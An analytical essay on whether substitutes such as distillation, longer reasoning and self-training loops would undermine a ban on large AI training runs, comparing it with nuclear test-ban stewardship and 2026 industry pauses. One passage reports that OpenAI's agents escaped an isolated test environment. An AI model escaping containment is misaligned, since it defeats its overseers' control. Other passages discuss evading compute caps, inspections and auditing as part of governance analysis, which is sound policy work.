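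If a ban stopped companies from training stronger teacher models, companies that rely on distillation would close in on the best public models and then have nothing better to copy. At present they can switch to each new release. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Epoch AI argues more generally that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a company catch up, and that only new methods and better data of its own could take it into the lead.

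The archive of old tests limits the weapons laboratories in much the same way. A student model can fall between its teachers, as a new warhead can fall between two tested designs. A developer might train a student on one model's mathematics and another's programming and get a model that is better overall than either. Apple researchers found cases in which a student predicted text better than its teacher. These gains are modest and do not advance the frontier.

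Distillation would still matter if it only spread existing frontier abilities more widely. Anthropic reports from its own experiments that a distilled student can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the teacher's outputs contain little on those subjects, and that the teacher's safeguards do not carry over. A ban that froze the teacher would do little to keep dangerous abilities in few hands unless the owner also withheld the model. Anthropic does not offer its Mythos models to the general public, and says it has seen no attempts to distill them.

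The comforting conclusion also assumes that followers depend on the leading models they learn from, and researchers disagree about how much they do. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, argues in *How distillation is used today* that a leading model's outputs are useful for starting a model off in a new field, but that most of the work is the extensive reinforcement learning that follows. He thinks distillation's share of the gains is shrinking, and notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that losing access to American models would not badly hamper Chinese companies. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt small independent companies most. Anthropic, by contrast, says that the rapid progress of the companies it accused depends "in significant part" on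 American models.

In 2023, ByteDance's founder reportedly barred his researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. This suggests that distillation speeds up progress but that a company can do without it.

Lambert's account seems more convincing for 2026, because a student model that only copies cannot learn from its own mistakes on new tasks. But if followers owe most of their progress to their own reinforcement learning, a ban that froze the teacher models would not stop them from improving.

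### Later training and longer reasoning

*Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to get more from a model after its main training run, drawn from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a trained model and training it further, and spending extra compute when the model is in use. Developers could use any of them to produce a leading model whose final training run stays below a threshold.

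The s1 researchers showed on a small scale how using more compute to run a model can improve its answers. When the model was about to stop reasoning, the software could instead add the word "Wait", which often led the model to check its work and correct an error. Doing this several times raised the AIME score from 50 to 57 per cent. The gains flattened out at six repetitions because the model began to repeat itself.

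Many proposals regulate only models trained with more than a set amount of compute. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord argues that this whole approach is in danger if models trained with less can match those above the threshold by reasoning for longer. The main reason he gives to doubt that they can is that many techniques reach a plateau that no amount of extra compute can lift. A model like GPT-4 might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase in compute for reasoning, and researchers need a long time to raise the plateau.

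Ord's warning applies to rules already in force. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and *Beyond Training* finds that none of the thresholds it compares imposes any duty based on the compute used to run a model after training. Ord expects serious problems for any rule that tried to count this compute. One difficulty is that a developer cannot know at the end of training how long customers will let the model reason.

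One limit on longer reasoning is that users pay for it on every question. Most customers would not pay a hundred times more for a somewhat better answer, but a developer might if it could keep the improvement.

### A model that teaches its successor

Distillation offers a way to keep it. The method needs problems with answers that a computer can check, such as programs that must pass a test or mathematical proofs:

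1. The model attempts a hard problem many times.
2. A checker throws out the failures.
3. The developer trains a successor on the successful attempts, so that it can often solve such problems at the first try.
4. The successor attempts harder problems, and the cycle begins again.

A model that solves a certain kind of problem once in a hundred attempts has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success in 300. A successor trained on these rare solutions can become better than its teacher. Reinforcement learning puts a single model through much the same process, rewarding each success. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero followed a similar cycle in 2017. It started from random play, searched ahead for better moves than it would have chosen without searching, trained on the results and reached superhuman strength at Go.

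This takes little compute compared with a large training run. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token. A model with 32 billion parameters that makes 300 attempts at each of 100,000 problems, using 10,000 tokens per attempt, needs about 2 × 10²² operations, or one five-hundredth of a 10²⁵ cap. Training the successor on one solution to each problem takes about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. About 99 per cent of the compute therefore goes into running the old model, which an inspector could easily mistake for ordinary use.

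The comparison with the test archive fails here because a weapons laboratory under zero yield cannot add a new nuclear explosion to its records, while a developer with a reliable checker can collect new successful solutions every day, including some that no earlier model had found. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) makes the related point that distillation separates what a model can do in use from the run that first trained it.

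The cycle has limits. A model that never solves a problem gives its successor nothing to learn from. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, finding one solution takes about three million attempts and 2 × 10²¹ operations, so 10²⁵ operations would cover only about 5,000 such problems. Much valuable work, such as judging a business plan or a long-term research strategy, cannot be checked quickly and reliably, and a successor trained on unchecked answers picks up its teacher's mistakes. The successor may also be too small to hold everything it would need to know.

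The best public evidence that this kind of training can advance frontier capabilities is the improvement from OpenAI's GPT-4o to o3, which came with little change in pretraining loss. But OpenAI could use as much compute as it liked for o3. Nobody has published a test of how many rounds continue to improve a model when total compute is capped.

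## Would such substitutes support or defeat a ban on large training runs?

No government has banned large training runs, so there is no direct evidence of how companies would adapt to one. The closest precedents are the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic imposed on their own training in 2026.

### The company pauses of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks while it tightened security and monitoring in its research systems. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and continued smaller ones to learn how its models behaved, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Days earlier, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported.

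Despite the stronger security, OpenAI's agents again got out of an isolated test environment, Kahn (2026) reported in September in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

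Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had meanwhile asked the whole industry to slow down. On 30 November he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to protect the model's parameters and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and other safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Its other research continued.

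### What the delay was worth

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. On that estimate, every two or three weeks of delay would postpone them by about one day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the estimate and thinks it slightly too low.

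The estimate comes from a computer model of AI progress. For each milestone, the forecasters estimate how much effective compute a company needs to reach it. One milestone is an AI so good at programming that a company would rather lose its software engineers than the AI. The forecasters first based the required amount on the length of the programming tasks that models could complete, but they now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up the companies' engineers and extend that trend (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). A policy's effect is how much it changes the dates when the milestones arrive.

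Anthropic's delay probably has so little effect because research continued during it. If training methods improve threefold a year, a run that starts in January is worth about 13 per cent more than a run of the same size that started in November. Researchers can also still use the company's latest finished model in their work. The main loss is a few weeks in which a better model would have sped up that work.

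Measures that slow the research itself have larger effects. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate how long such waits would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, proposes that a company use at most 15 per cent of its compute for capability research.

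| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks to AI that can do all AI research; 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months to AI that can do all AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
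| 15 per cent cap on capability research from January 2027 | About a year to the "intelligence explosion", when AI systems rapidly improve their successors |

These figures all come from one research group or its model, and they assume very fast progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that by November all the project's forecasters expected AI that could replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. If the forecasters are wrong, the numbers of days will change, but the ranking probably will not, because a company loses more when its research slows for years than when it postpones a single run. The figures also cover only time, not the security and alignment that Anthropic delayed its run to improve.

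### Why a ban would differ from a pause

Anthropic postponed a run that it still intends to carry out at full size, whereas a ban would forbid it. If the cap were far below the largest earlier runs, companies would need years of improvements in methods to get back to where they were. The estimate of two to three days therefore shows that a halt to training achieves little while research continues and the large run is only weeks away, but not that a ban would achieve little.

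A company facing a ten-year ban would also reorganise to get the most out of small runs, which no company would do in six weeks. Its researchers would put more effort into the substitutes than any company has reason to today, so past rates of improvement may be a poor guide to future ones.

The pauses were also voluntary, and each company judged for itself whether it needed one. In August OpenAI and Anthropic reached opposite conclusions. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that paused alone for a year would probably lose its lead, while under a ban its rivals would have to stop too.

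Even so, a short pause can grow into something lasting, as the nine-month American moratorium on nuclear tests did.

### Nuclear and AI substitutes compared

Laboratory science mostly preserves existing warheads, although designers now also use it for new ones. Stored AI models do not age, so companies would use the substitutes mainly to gain new abilities. Under a low cap, better algorithms and distillation would at first only rebuild or spread existing abilities. Reinforcement learning starts from the best stored model, so it could advance the frontier from the first day of the ban.

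Weapon designers cannot add to their nuclear test records, while AI developers can keep adding training data wherever a computer can check their models' answers. The stock of data is closer to fixed for work that nobody can check quickly, such as long-term planning, because the best examples are those that people and existing models can already write. A ban would therefore hold back some abilities more than others. Mathematics and programming, on which AI research depends heavily, could keep improving because their answers are easy to check.

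Outsiders can detect a large nuclear test from the other side of the world, and a large training run is also hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips. Substitutes for large training runs are much harder to detect, since fine-tuning can take less than an hour on a small cluster of chips, and running a model to produce training data looks much like serving customers. Foreign governments cannot see inside American subcritical experiments either, but those experiments are unlikely to upset the balance between arsenals. An AI developer could use an undetected substitute to take the lead, so other countries would have more reason to demand inspections.

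The test ban needed the support of a few laboratory directors, whom the government could win over with a budget and a mission. More people would have the power to block an AI ban. In September the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's call to slow down, but Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, had dissented two days before (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies had already signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*).

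People who support slower AI development may still oppose a ban. Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI says it will press for international standards on when development should slow or stop. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, though Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Public opinion would help a ban more than it helped stewardship. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, cites an October poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

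Money is the hardest part of winning over the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to list their shares, and investors expect better models from them. The companies are therefore most likely to support a substitute that lets them keep improving their models, which a ban would be meant to prevent.

The two bans would also end differently. A country that left the test ban would need time to prepare a site and would then learn from one explosion after another. A company could start a large run as soon as it had enough chips in one place. If training methods had become three times as efficient each year during a three-year ban, the first run at the old size would have 27 times the effective compute of the last one before the ban, without any new chips. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects to a pause partly for this kind of reason, because he thinks halting progress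 and resuming it in a worse position would be a blunder. Weapon designers could also save up untested ideas, but the American laboratories have kept their designs close to tested ones.

### The case that substitutes would support a ban

States and companies are more likely to follow a rule if they give up less by following it. Under a training-run ban, people could keep using existing models, and better methods would make those models' abilities cheaper every year. Hospitals, schools and software firms would have less reason to lobby against the ban. Researchers would still have interesting problems to work on, so fewer of them would move to a country outside the agreement.

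Substitutes could also reduce the fear of falling behind. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI systems do more of the work, a country with more compute can run more of them as researchers or workers. It could therefore stop its largest training runs and still use its chips to stay ahead. American restraint might also slow China. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies would then have weaker American models to distil and weaker methods to steal. Parrack's argument is less reassuring for China, which would have to accept a ban that left its rival with about nine times the compute.

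Supporters of a ban could also accept that it would become less effective over time. A delay of a few years is worth having if governments and companies use the time to make AI safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants a slower pace so that work on preventing risks can catch up. For that purpose, slow improvement under the cap is acceptable if allowing it keeps everyone in the agreement.

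### The case that they would defeat it

A training run, unlike a nuclear test, makes the finished product. If a company reaches a dangerous capability with a better method and a tenth of the compute, its model is just as dangerous as one from a banned run. A cap on compute therefore prohibits only one way of making such a model. Under a zero-yield test ban, by contrast, no laboratory can fully replace a test of a radically new warhead.

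Efficiency gains also make the ban harder to enforce, because each year inspectors would have more developers to watch, each using fewer chips. The leading companies could use the chips freed from giant runs to do experiments, produce training data or run thousands of copies of an existing model as researchers.

Those chips would also threaten the ban's stability. The longer the ban lasted, the more a country could gain by being the first to leave, and the more each would suspect the others of preparing to. Suspicion might grow even if no country intended to leave, because a stock of good methods looks the same whether or not its owner plans to use it. A country could leave as abruptly as the Soviet Union left the testing pause in 1961, using chips that had been working legally the day before.

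This argument is the stronger one against a ban that caps only compute and aims to stop AI from becoming more capable. Better algorithms would make such a ban ineffective within years, and reinforcement learning on existing models might do so sooner. The case for substitutes is stronger if the ban aims to gain a few years. Both sides are describing the same improvement, so most proposed remedies try to slow the substitutes without abolishing them.

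### Falling thresholds

The simplest remedy is to lower the cap as methods improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025, would allow this. As Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set it out, the agreement would work at three levels:

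- **Above 10²⁴ operations**, no training run may take place.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴**, a developer needs approval, and the coalition's authorities monitor the run.
- **Below 10²²**, developers need no permission.

The upper limit is just under the training compute of some well-known models. Scher and colleagues list DeepSeek's R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's free model gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, the largest legal run would be equivalent to R1's in about 15 months. Scher and colleagues expect legal runs to produce better models over time, and would let negotiators change the thresholds before or after the agreement takes effect.

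At that rate, regulators would have to lower the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²² operations in about four years to hold effective compute steady. Sixteen H100 chips running at full speed perform 10²² operations in about a week. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 such chips at roughly $500,000 in 2025, and the draft would allow a cluster of that size outside monitored facilities. The ban would therefore cover runs that inspectors had no regular means of detecting, and it would apply to universities and small firms that nobody had thought dangerous.

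Regulators would also have to know how fast methods were improving, but companies keep their best methods secret. A falling threshold would not apply to models trained before the ban, so the companies with the strongest stored models would lose least.

### Limits on experiment compute

Larsen and Dean's cap deals with this more directly, because it limits the compute that companies use to find better methods. In their example, a company cuts capability research from 64 per cent of its compute to 19 per cent. The share used to serve customers rises from 19 per cent to 51 per cent, and the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4 per cent to 11 per cent.

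How much this slows progress depends on how far researchers need experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45.

If a company cut experiment compute from 64 to 15 per cent of its total and labour stayed the same, progress would fall to about 52 per cent of its former speed. Tadepalli also estimates that AI caused less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, because the company had greatly increased its experiment compute. METR's figure is about 80 per cent. If he is right, limiting experiment compute would slow progress more than METR's account suggests.

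However, a company could offset a cap on the share of compute used for experiments by increasing its total compute. With a little over four times as much, it could do as many experiments under a 15 per cent cap as it had done at 64 per cent. The cap would therefore have to fall over time or apply to the number of operations. Some discoveries, including the transformer, also need very little compute.

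Enforcement depends on knowing what every chip is doing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that this is true of nearly any limit on research, including a waiting period, because a company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. He wants companies to report regularly how they use their compute and outside auditors to check the reports.

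Dean and Larsen accept in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), the fuller version of their proposal, that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic form of auditing. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent with further measures. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total compute, the company could spend 21 per cent on capability research and report 15. That is a large error, but the company would still be well below the 64 per cent in their example.

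Auditors would also have to distinguish capability research from other research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as either, and companies would describe borderline projects in whichever way suited them. The weapons laboratories have similar freedom in judging which changes to a warhead count as preserving it.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would combine a compute cap with waiting periods if politics allowed, because the cap slows research at once and a waiting period has more lasting benefits. Both measures leave scientists free to think about and publish what they like, which makes them easier to defend than a ban on research. They would work best inside one country, though. A government would have to let foreign auditors look at its companies' work in detail before a rival would trust the reports.

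### The research restrictions in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues go further because they want to prevent superintelligence for as long as alignment remains unsolved, potentially for decades. Over such a period, even slow improvement in methods would defeat a cap. Their draft agreement would prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would use interviews, whistleblowers and other methods to find forbidden research. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first executive council.

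The test-ban treaty does not restrict weapon design, as India complained in 1996. MIRI's draft would address the equivalent complaint about AI, because it would bind the companies best able to manage without large training runs.

Enforcing the restrictions would be much harder than counting chips. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, found in his own study that some innovations need almost no computation. A small group could work out such a method on paper and test it on ordinary equipment. Interviews and whistleblowers are useful when many people know about a project, but companies increasingly use AI systems to do research, so a secret project would need fewer people. An inspector might also be unable to tell what a method was for, because one that cuts the cost of serving customers often cuts the cost of training.

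The objection about scientific freedom is at least as serious. Much AI research is done in universities and published openly, and it overlaps with statistics, optimisation and computer engineering. Officials would have to decide which questions scientists could study, and their decisions would carry legal penalties. Cautious researchers would probably also avoid related subjects that the rules allowed. Scher and colleagues say the restrictions would be narrow but might expand later. They acknowledge that the agreement would create some openings for authoritarian abuse, though they expect less risk of it than on the present course. They also admit that it would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and impose costs on industry.

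How strong these objections are depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as unacceptable. Someone who thinks the risk is that high could reasonably accept limits on some kinds of research, while someone who thinks it remote would see censorship with little benefit. But anyone who wants a halt lasting decades has to face these objections, because a cap on compute alone would not last that long.

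The draft has also become weaker with time. The paper that proposed it in November 2025 judged it technically sufficient if states adopted it then, but warned that advances in AI could make it less effective. Models trained since then are stronger, are already stored, and do much more AI research. The paper also said that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

### Safety research as a closer counterpart to stewardship

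The central task of stockpile stewardship is to judge whether existing weapons are sound. Developing better algorithms is more like designing new warheads. Stewardship is closer to testing whether existing models are safe, monitoring their behavior and correcting their faults, and customers could keep using the models in the meantime.

Companies have begun to move in this direction. Anthropic reassigned its 100 or so employees during the delay, and OpenAI now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The Next Web reported that OpenAI's new monitoring uses 20 per cent of compute. In Larsen and Dean's example, most of the compute taken from capability research goes to customers and some goes to safety, so it includes both halves of the counterpart.

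Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to ask where the compute for safety research should come from. In the model, a company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, moving compute from customers to safety research early cuts it to 51 per cent. If the chance is 25 per cent, the same move cuts it to 14 per cent. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule he tested that also cuts capability research.

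On those assumptions, a company could get most of the benefit without slowing its progress. But Gan chose the starting probabilities, and nobody has measured how much a given amount of research improves safety, so the figures only show what follows from his assumptions. The model also compares customers' losses with safety gains, whereas a ban would take the compute from large training runs and could leave customers better off.

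Safety research can also turn into capability research. Gan finds that a company loses little by committing compute before it knows which safety methods will work, unless the safety work also advances capability. Subcritical experiments have the same problem, since the United States uses them both to check old warheads and to prepare new ones. Techniques that make a model more trustworthy usually make it more useful too, and a company under a ban would have good reason to favour those that do both.

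Amodei wants Congress to pass rules that roughly resemble the yearly warhead assessments. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, let government agencies or licensed organisations test it, and give resident evaluators roughly the access employees have. Under stewardship, the laboratories judge their own warheads and a rival laboratory checks them. Resident evaluators from outside would be more independent, provided companies could not limit what they reported.

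It is less clear that safety researchers know enough to do the job. Weapon scientists can check their work against old tests, but nobody has a record of models much stronger than today's, so methods that work on current models may fail on later ones. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for the systems the company is trying to build. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low will take many years of slower progress, which would require an agreement with China because the American lead is much shorter than that.

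Safety research also would not give companies the new capability they had given up, or protect a country whose rival broke the ban. Stewardship left the same two gaps, and states accepted them because they already had working arsenals. AI companies compete with each new model, so their investors would be less patient. A government could require companies to use compute for safety research, much as Congress funds the weapons laboratories, but it would have to offer investors something in return or overrule them.

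Success would also affect the two bans differently. Each year that the laboratories find the warheads sound, the United States has another reason not to test. Scher and colleagues want a halt that lasts only until developers can build superintelligence safely, so a breakthrough in safety research would be a reason to end it. Companies that wanted to resume large runs would therefore gain from declaring the problem solved, and evaluators would have to be able to tell them if it was not.
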